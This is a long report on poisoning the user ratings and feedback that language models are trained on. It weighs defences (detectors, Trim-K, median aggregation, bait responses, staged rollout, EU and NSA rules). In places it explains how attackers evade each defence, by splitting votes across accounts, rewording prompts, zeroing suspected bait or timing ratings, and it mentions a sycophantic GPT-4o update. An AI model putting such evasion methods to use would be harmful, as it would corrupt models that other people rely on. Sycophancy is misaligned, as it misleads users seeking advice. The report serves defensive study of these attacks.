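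That calculation assumes the detector will still catch 90% after the attacker learns how it works. Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings of their random-choice prompt and found that mixing them worked as well as using a single wording in multiple-choice tests, and slightly better in open-ended tests. An attacker could therefore avoid a filter for repeated prompts with almost no loss of effectiveness.

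False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 100 of a million ratings are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged ratings are poisoned, so investigating them all would take a lot of work for little result. Discarding them loses 1% of the honest data, which does little harm if the false alarms are spread evenly but more if they mostly remove one group's complaints.

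Influence estimates start from a behaviour someone has already noticed and approximate how much it would change if the operator left a given example out of training, usually by comparing gradients. The inner product of gradients that explains how one user's rating can affect the model's answer to another user's question can also help identify the ratings that pushed the model towards that answer.

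In the 100-against-20 example, removing one attacking vote changes the reward gap by $\ln(99/20) - \ln(100/20)$, or −0.01, while removing one honest vote changes it by +0.05. Each attacking vote looks nearly harmless because 99 others remain. If the operator groups the votes by account and removes one of the attacker's four accounts, the gap falls by 0.29, which is much easier to notice. Influence estimates therefore work better with good records of where votes came from, and an attacker can make the estimates less useful by spreading the votes over more accounts.

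An operator can also check ratings against a signal that users don't control. Hillel and colleagues' attack on code is a good candidate for this check, because a security scanner can flag a program that doesn't verify a website's identity, however many users upvote it. The signals need to come from different sources, because an attacker could, for example, use one account to fake both of the user reactions that Meta predicts when it selects data.

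A second signal adds little on subjects it doesn't cover. For example, a reward model trained on annotators' rankings probably can't distinguish a good obscure investment fund from a bad one. An operator also can't discard every rating that contradicts its annotators, because it collects ratings partly to learn what the annotators missed.

### Training on labels that may be false

Yang and colleagues designed a version of DPO that limits the effect of flipped labels without trying to find them. It builds on their earlier result that, for a simple policy with fixed features, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The operator can calculate the size of that change before training:

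$$s_i = \beta\,\|\Delta\psi_i\|$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The value is the same whether the recorded label is true or false. Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest $s_i$ and trains on the rest.

If the attacker has flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

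$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $\delta$ is the highest $s_i$ among the remaining comparisons, and $B$ is the change that removing comparisons would cause even if every label were true. For example, with $K = 100$, $N = 10{,}100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the second term is 0.001. Under further assumptions about training, Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the trained policy can move.

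The guarantee holds even against attackers who know the defence, but it doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without any defence, $K$ flips move the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest values of $s_i$, divided by $N$. Yang and colleagues' formula for bounding $B$ without access to clean labels always gives a value at least that large. Trimming can have the smaller bound only if the comparisons it removes would have pulled training in much the same direction as the rest.

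Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K in the experiment that compared random and concentrated errors, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table again shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean data, so lower is better. The "penalty" discourages training from moving the weights away from their starting point. The last row shows an existing method by Chowdhury and colleagues that corrects for random errors at a known rate.

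| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the highest $s_i$ | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. It removed only 42% of the comparisons flipped by Yang and colleagues' earlier attack, which chooses labels to push the policy towards a particular target, and trimming alone made the result worse. Combining trimming with the penalty helped a great deal, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. Trimming reduced the divergence by a further 9%.

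The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, so an operator that tested defences only on random flips would have picked it.

Flipping 30% of the labels is a severe test, and the defence looks less attractive against smaller attacks. In further experiments on three datasets with 6,000 comparisons each, Trim-K with the penalty ended up 2 to 2.6 times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO when 5% of the labels were flipped in a targeted attack. At 20%, the defended policy was closer than ordinary DPO on all three datasets. Since an ordinary user would control far less than 5% of the ratings, an operator might lose more by using this defence than by leaving it out.

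The operator also has to guess $K$, losing the guarantee if the guess is too low and throwing away good data if it is too high. Yang and colleagues chose $K$ with the help of a clean policy, which a real operator wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the value they chose removed nothing in eight of nine runs, even though 20% of the labels were false.

These experiments used only non-adaptive attackers, whose flips were fixed before the defence was applied. An attacker who knew about Trim-K could choose to flip only comparisons just below its cutoff. The guarantee also applies to flipped labels in a fixed dataset, which fits a dishonest paid rater better than a user who adds new prompts and ratings. In a neural network, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

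Other theoretical work bounds the error in terms of $\varepsilon$, the corrupted share of the data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the best bounds grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but existing ones for RLHF grow with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the data covers a narrower range of behaviour. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% divides the first kind of bound by 100 and the second by only 10. A model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on one rarely discussed subject.

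### Aggregation that removes the incentive to lie

An operator could combine ratings so that nobody gains by lying, rather than tolerating false labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that existing methods aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

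Strategyproofness can reduce social welfare, which here means the average value of the policy to the raters. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten raters, no matter how much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, to show that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Welfare can then be low because the fixed rater may disagree with everyone else, or because both options may be nearly worthless.

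Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently, for instance by making them shorter without changing their tone. They fit a separate reward model for each rater, take the median of each weight across raters, and choose a policy that does well even under cautious estimates of those weights.

The median helps because exaggeration barely affects it. Suppose five raters' weights on recommending a certain fund are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The mean is 2.04 but the median is 0.1, and the median would stay at 0.1 even if the fifth rater reported 1,000. An attacker with three of the five accounts can set the median to anything, so this defence also depends on each account belonging to a different person.

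The method also needs a lot of data from every rater. Ignoring constants, one part of the error grows as $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, $d$ is the number of features, and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, each has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same. That is feasible for a small paid team but not for millions of users who seldom click thumbs-up. Even with enough data, the method is only approximately strategyproof.

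When feedback keeps arriving, the operator can also use an online method by Hao and Duan. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the method learns which rater is most accurate and adjusts each rater's weight to encourage honest reports. An attacker could rate accurately until their weight is high and then lie about one subject. Most ordinary users would also rate too rarely to build a record.

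### Probing a customer's reward

A service that lets customers supply the reward can't solve the problem by checking accounts, because each customer is allowed to control the score. Huang and colleagues propose a defence called Bait, which tests the reward function itself. It uses a separate model trained to write harmful responses. For each prompt, the provider mixes a few of these responses into the group it sends to the customer for scoring, without revealing which they are.

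The provider then compares the bait's average score with that of the other responses. If the bait's average is at least as high, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in the group, so that training discourages responses the customer rated highly. The provider trains only on its own model's responses, not on the bait.

In the default test, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a mixture of 80% ordinary tasks and 20% harmful requests. Six of the 24 responses in each group were bait. The model's average harmfulness score was 6.75 before training, 28.6 after training without a defence, and 6.8 after training with Bait. Its accuracy on the ordinary task didn't get worse. With two other tasks, Bait reduced harmfulness from 59.4 to 14.5 and from 61.1 to 22.0, but these results varied widely between runs.

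Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged about 75% of the ordinary groups, because the model failed every attempt in them and a tie counts as harmful. These errors did little damage, since reversing a set of zeros changes nothing. The defence added 3.8% to training time and 46.7% to memory use.

Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who guesses that the highest-scoring responses are bait and sets their scores to zero. The share of harmful groups that Bait missed rose from about 5% to 30%, but the trained model became no more harmful, because the attacker also zeroed some of the model's own harmful responses and so punished the behaviour they wanted. When each group had only one bait response, however, the attack raised the harmfulness score from 6.1 to 13.7.

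Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If $m$ of the responses in a group are bait and make up no more than half of it, the chance of missing a harmful reward is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{m g^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the expected difference in average scores and $C$ is the highest possible score. With $m = 6$, $g = 7$ and $C = 10$, the limit is 46%, compared with the 5% observed. An attacker who could recognise every bait response and lower its score by 7 would reduce $g$ to zero. The limit would then be 200%, which rules out nothing. The defence therefore depends on keeping the bait hard to recognise, and Huang and colleagues tried only one way of recognising it. Bait also wouldn't catch a reward that favours a particular product unless the bait responses favoured it too.

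### Testing the finished model

General benchmarks are poor at detecting narrow poisoning because they contain few or no questions on the affected subject. If a 1,000-question benchmark has one such question and poisoning makes the model get it wrong, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points. That is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for a model that scores about 63%. This is why the poisoned Zephyr model's score could stay almost flat.

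An unchanged benchmark score is only weak evidence against narrow poisoning. Suppose 1% of updates contain narrow poisoning, and the score stays the same for 94% of those and 95% of clean updates. An unchanged score then lowers the probability of narrow poisoning only from 1% to about 0.99%. The benchmark is still useful for catching broad damage.

A more sensitive comparison uses a reward model trained only on trusted data, such as annotators' rankings. The old and new models answer the same prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the operator checks each subject for a drop in score. An overall average, like a benchmark, can hide the problem, because a drop of 2 points on 0.1% of prompts lowers the average by only 0.002. The method also works only if the reward model gives faulty answers lower scores, and an attacker can choose a subject on which a persuasive lie scores as well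 as the truth.

A tester who knows which subject to examine needs only a small sample of answers to find the poison. In Hillel and colleagues' strongest news attack, 8% of open-ended answers were poisoned, so 36 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For insecure code, where the rate was 60%, four answers would be enough. Multiple-choice questions tend to exaggerate the problem, which makes them a sensitive test if the operator compares the results with the previous model's.

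Choosing which subjects to test is much harder, because the attacker can pick any of them. An operator could start with subjects where the feedback log shows that a few accounts supply most of the ratings, then add those where someone could profit from a biased answer. These tests would still miss a backdoor unless the prompts happened to contain its trigger.

### Staged release and rollback

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits how many people encounter a fault, and it may reveal faults that the tests missed. It works best for changes that affect many conversations. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 concerns the poisoned subject. A one-day release to 1% of users would cover about 100,000 conversations, and about one would be affected. Nobody is likely to notice a pattern, so the operator would probably release the poisoned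 model to everyone.

If somebody finds the fault later, the operator can restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That version has to predate the poisoned ratings, and the operator also has to remove those ratings from the training data, or the next round of training will reintroduce the problem. Both steps depend on a record of which ratings went into each version.

Rollback is harder when a model updates continuously. With a five-hour cycle like Composer's, an operator that discovers the poisoning after two weeks must discard or repeat about 67 updates. Users will also have been reacting to the poisoned model's output during that time. If they kept its insecure code, for example, the log now contains honest acceptances of that code from users with no connection to the attacker.

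## Whether live feedback needs the same controls as training data

In May 2025, six government agencies advised organisations to protect users' feedback as carefully as training data. The agencies were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) explains that an operator has to test a model again whenever it adds new data or user feedback, so such data needs "the same security standards as AI training data".

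The need to retest doesn't settle how strictly an operator should guard the feedback. A fuller argument for the agencies' conclusion has four premises:

1. Training on feedback changes a model as training on other data does.
2. Outsiders can supply the feedback.
3. Checks made before a release don't cover feedback that arrives afterwards.
4. Operators can apply their controls on training data to feedback.

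If the first three premises are true, an operator that guards its datasets but not its ratings still leaves attackers a way to manipulate the model. The fourth premise matters because there is no point in requiring controls that can't work on feedback.

### Can feedback change more than style?

People often think preference training teaches a model only how to phrase what it already knows. If so, poisoned ratings might make a chatbot rude or long-winded but could hardly make it dangerous, and ratings would need less protection than the text a model learns facts from.

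This objection is partly right. In the experiments with an ordinary user's ratings, invented facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers. But the same kind of attack made a model write insecure code in 60% of its answers, which is more than a change of style.

A change of style can also do harm. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". If someone asks whether to stop taking their medication, a chatbot that has learned to agree with people gives different advice, even if its factual knowledge hasn't changed.

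How far live feedback counts as training data depends on the product. When Tencent trains its code-completion model on users' edits, those edits are fully training data. A rating gives an attacker less control than an edit does. If the operator's staff only read the ratings and never train a model on them, the ratings aren't training data, and an operator that can't protect its feedback could choose to work this way.

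### Does volume dilute an attack?

The public can submit ratings, but one hostile user among millions may not matter. When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies recommend diluting them by adding clean data until it outnumbers them. They note that this can't repair a model that has already finished training.

Dilution is unreliable for feedback because honest ratings counteract an attack mainly when they cover the same subject. The agencies suggest getting more clean data through augmentation, which means creating slightly altered copies of existing examples, but this can also fail. If a log contains 10,000 ratings, of which 100 are poisoned, an operator that makes two altered copies of each will have 30,000 ratings, of which 300 are poisoned, so the share is still 1%. Augmentation dilutes the poison only if the operator copies data it already knows to be clean.

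Some products may also come to rely on ratings from fewer users. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If everyone rates equally often, one user among a million supplies 0.0001% of the ratings, while one among 200 employees supplies 0.5%. A poisoned version would reach only those 200 people, so the attacker's influence would be more concentrated but no larger in total. The attacker would also need an account inside the organisation, so access rights matter more than the volume of ratings.

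Web-crawled training data, like live feedback, comes from outsiders. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker could poison some web-scale datasets for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60, by buying expired domains that the datasets link to. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they lack the resources to check until there is a way to establish trust in it. Ratings from unknown accounts are more like web-crawled data than like a dataset from a known supplier, so by the same reasoning, an operator that can't check its ratings shouldn't train on them.

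### Can tests of the next version catch the damage?

Nobody can test a model on ratings that don't exist yet, so the third premise is true of any single release. But with ordinary retraining, later ratings can't affect anyone until the operator releases another version, which the operator can also test.

That works well against broad damage that the tests measure, but poorly against narrow poisoning or broad changes that nobody tests for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

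A test also has to be able to stop a release. OpenAI said the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. It was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but had used these more to track progress than to block launches. An operator could therefore measure a problem caused by poisoned feedback and release the model anyway.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline if the operator compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. Suppose the operator's tests can't detect a drop of less than 0.5 points, and poisoned feedback lowers the score by 0.1 points in every cycle. With a release every five hours, or about 34 a week, the model could lose about 3.4 points in a week without failing any comparison. The operator can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version, since the total drop would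 reach 0.5 points after five releases.

A more sensitive test would raise more false alarms. If it wrongly failed 5% of harmless checkpoints, the operator would get nearly two false alarms a week and might start to ignore them.

Some systems change without a new release that the operator could test. A lesson saved to memory can affect the next conversation, as can an update to an adapter that learns while in use. For these systems, the operator has to check feedback before the system learns from it or monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

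### Would controls slow updates and silence dissent?

Controls that delay feedback make it outdated. Jackson and colleagues say that training Composer on reactions to an older version would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor held all its feedback for two weeks to check for poison, it would train on reactions to a model about 67 versions behind the current one.

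Most controls take far less than two weeks. Software can record which account sent a rating, apply a limit per account and save a copy of the training data well within five hours. Human review is slower, but an operator can reserve it for feedback that looks suspicious or comes from new accounts. The objection is therefore a strong argument against holding all feedback, but not against controls in general.

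Losing honest dissent is the more serious harm. The NSA and its partners advise operators to remove suspicious data points before training and to reduce the effect of outliers, but an outlier among opinions may reflect an unusual need rather than an error. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users rely on screen readers, which often handle tables badly, and they downvote every answer that contains a table. Their ratings are repetitive and concentrated on one feature, so a filter for coordinated attacks could easily remove them, and the next version might then use more tables.

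The agencies also advise operators to make training data represent everything relevant to a topic. An operator that automatically deletes unusual ratings would struggle to follow that advice.

Limiting each account's influence is safer for dissenters than filtering by opinion, because the limit applies whatever a user thinks. If each account gets one vote, 1,000 screen-reader users keep 1,000 votes, while an attacker with 20 accounts has 20. If an operator does filter by opinion, they should review the flagged ratings before discarding any.

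Checking identities can also discourage dissent because someone might not complain about a company's chatbot if they had to show the company a passport first. An operator can reduce this problem by storing each rating with a random code and keeping the link between the code and the person's name elsewhere.

### What "the same controls" could mean

The claim that live feedback needs the same controls as training data is wrong if it means identical procedures. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to use data only from authoritative sources where possible, and to consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data. An operator can ask a data supplier for this certification, but can't ask every user who gives feedback for it. The agencies probably didn't mean that the procedures should be identical, because they consider it impractical to prescribe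 exact methods for filtering web-scale data.

Full manual review also doesn't transfer to live feedback. A company can read every example in a dataset of a few thousand, but each of Composer's cycles starts with billions of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 50,000 hours to read one billion tokens, so 10,000 people would be needed to finish within a five-hour cycle.

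Staff could instead read a random sample of 500 reactions. If 1% of reactions were poisoned, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned reaction. If 0.01% were poisoned, the chance would be only 5%. Staff would still have to recognise a poisoned reaction when they read it.

The claim could also mean equal strictness, for example running the same detector with the same threshold on feedback and on datasets. This would protect feedback less well, because a fixed dataset goes through the detector once, while a user can try again in every cycle. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacks. An attack on the dataset gets through 10% of the time, but someone who tries in ten successive cycles gets through at least once with probability

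$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

To keep that chance at 10%, the detector would have to catch about 99% of attempts. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent and that the attacker can try again after a failure. If the operator closes an account each time it detects an attack, the attacker has to keep buying new accounts.

The claim that live feedback needs the same controls as training data is most defensible if it means that both need the same level of protection, even if the specific controls differ. The operator decides how much risk of a successful attack it will accept, then uses whatever controls reduce the risk to that level for each kind of data. For live feedback, this could mean less manual review and more limits on accounts than for training data.

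It is harder to verify that live feedback and training data are equally well protected than to verify that they go through the same procedures, and a company could claim equal protection without evidence. It could get some evidence by running a drill in a private copy of the pipeline. Staff would submit false but harmless ratings about an invented subject, count how many got past the filters, and test whether the trained model changed. They could also plant similar examples in a purchased dataset and compare the results. A drill can't rule out attacks that the staff didn't think of, but it would reveal a control that fails against an obvious one.

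### Where feedback needs more than a dataset

Unlike a fixed dataset, live feedback needs rate limits per account and per subject, along with some check that different accounts belong to different people. It also needs continuous monitoring, because an attacker can learn from the results. Someone who has rated answers about an investment fund can ask the next version of the model about the fund, see whether the ratings worked and change tactics. With a five-hour update cycle, they could do this several times a day. Someone who plants text in a pre-training dataset may wait months for the finished model, and can't revise the text afterwards.

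The NSA and its partners consider gradual changes in data more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks, and they suggest using speed to tell them apart. Speed is a doubtful guide for ratings, because an honest campaign can bring in ten thousand downvotes overnight, and an attacker can supply 100 ratings in under three weeks by submitting only five a day.

Whether a change looks abrupt depends on how the operator counts ratings. If a subject normally gets one rating a day, five extra ratings are a sixfold increase, but they are too few to notice in a total of 500,000. An operator that counts ratings by subject is therefore more likely to notice them, though it still has to find out who sent them.

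An attacker could send ratings just before a known training cutoff, much as an attacker can time false edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times twice a month, so a false edit made just before a snapshot can be copied before anyone corrects it. The agencies recommend taking the snapshot in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. An operator could apply the same idea to feedback by holding ratings from new accounts for a random time. The attacker then couldn't rely on the timing, and most of the feedback would stay fresh.

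### The controls one by one

The table compares what seven common controls involve for a fixed dataset and for live feedback.

| Control | Fixed dataset | Live feedback | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin records | The supplier, the collection date and a digital signature on the files | The account, the time, the model version and the server's copy of the response | Staff can't trace a bad behaviour to the data that caused it |
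| Access rights | A few named staff can add or change examples | Users can add ratings but can't alter stored ones, and few staff can change ratings or reward weights | An insider or intruder changes labels unnoticed |
| Versioning | A saved copy of each revision | A saved list of the feedback used for each checkpoint | Staff can't tell which models a bad batch reached |
| Quarantine | New files wait until they pass checks | Feedback from new accounts or sudden bursts waits, and the rest goes ahead | Poison enters training before anyone has looked |
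| Approval | A person approves the dataset before training | A person approves the reward and the filtering rules, and automatic tests approve each checkpoint | A harmful change goes out because nobody had the job of stopping it |
| Rollback | Staff restore the earlier data and retrain | Staff restore a clean checkpoint and remove the bad ratings, along with later reactions to the poisoned model | The poison returns in the next round of training |
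| Incident response | Staff withdraw the files and warn others who trained on them | Staff stop updates, suspend the accounts and warn people who used the affected versions | Harm continues while staff decide what to do |

The NSA and its partners recommend digital signatures for training data, including the data used in RLHF. The operator signs the original data, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. A signature lets the operator check who approved a record and whether anyone has altered it since. It would reveal that an intruder had swapped stored labels, but not that a user's rating was dishonest from the start.

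The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database. Software can do this check quickly, so the check suits a five-hour cycle much better than manual review.

An append-only record, where staff can add entries but not change old ones, needs some adjustment for feedback because users may ask the operator to delete their conversations and staff may need to remove poisoned ratings. The agencies accept that operators may have to delete older material. An operator could delete the text of the conversation but keep a coded entry recording that a rating existed and which checkpoints used it.

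Approval has to change the most. A person who had to approve 34 checkpoints a week would probably soon approve them without looking, and wouldn't have time to read the underlying feedback. It makes more sense for people to review the rules that turn feedback into rewards, since one faulty rule can affect every update. For example, a reviewer who asked what Composer could gain by breaking a tool call might have spotted that problem before it occurred.

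### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding duties relevant to feedback, but only for high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A general chatbot or a code editor would normally fall outside this category.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

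Suppose a recruitment system ranks graduates of one university too low. Recruiters rarely see those candidates and so rarely choose them. If the system treats not being chosen as negative feedback, it will rank later graduates of that university even lower. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a cause of natural changes in data, separately from attacks. The duty in paragraph 4 therefore matters even when every recruiter is honest.

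Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training dataset. It doesn't mention ratings, but ratings that an operator trains on are most naturally read as part of that dataset.

It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a user who lies in a rating. Its general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A provider might argue that a user with an ordinary account is authorised, because they have permission to rate. A regulator could reply that permission to give feedback doesn't extend to poisoning the model, and this reading seems closer to the rule's purpose.

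Article 15 requires security measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. That fits equal assurance for datasets and feedback better than identical procedures, which the article doesn't require.

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet, because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. EUR-Lex lists the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as in force, and the National Law Review reports that it took effect on July 27, 2026. Under the signed text from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

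Systems released before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether repeated training on feedback counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a recruitment system released in November 2027 could keep learning from its users for years without having to meet Article 15. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, whatever their release date.

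The amended law also gives the European Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the plans that providers must use to monitor their high-risk systems after release. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A company whose poisoned model caused serious harm could therefore have to report the incident as well as repair the model.

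### What the security guidance advises

The six agencies' guidance is only advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it. These are mostly organisations that use AI in their own work. Companies that run public chatbots can follow the recommendations but aren't the main audience.

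The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, also offers voluntary advice. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulation of data for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding. It doesn't mention user ratings, though an operator that fine-tunes a model on them could reasonably apply the same advice.

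Several of OWASP's recommendations correspond to controls in the table. They include tracking where data came from and how it changed, keeping versions of datasets, filtering out anomalies, and limiting a model's exposure to unverified sources. OWASP also recommends simulating attacks, which could include submitting false ratings as a test.

It also recommends storing information from users in a searchable database, so that an operator can change it without retraining the model. The operator would then face retrieval poisoning instead of feedback poisoning, but retrieval poisoning is easier to repair.

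OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks on August 3. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth, mainly because the risk of giving AI agents too much freedom rose from sixth to third. Invicti, another security company, writes that the poisoning entry now also covers "fine-tuning subversion". Because the list ranks risks relative to one another, the lower rank doesn't show that poisoning has become less dangerous.

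### What developers have published

Developers have published more about testing and release than about protecting feedback when it arrives. OpenAI, like Jackson and colleagues, concentrates on tests and monitoring, while Meta and Tencent also describe how they filter users' data.

In their write-ups, neither OpenAI nor Cursor mentions a quarantine for suspicious feedback or a way to remove one account's ratings after training. Either company may have these controls but not disclose them, since details of a filter can help an attacker get past it.

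A company could disclose a lot without giving that help. It could confirm that it limits each account's influence but keep the limit secret. It could also let an outside auditor submit false ratings to a private copy of the pipeline and publish how many got through.
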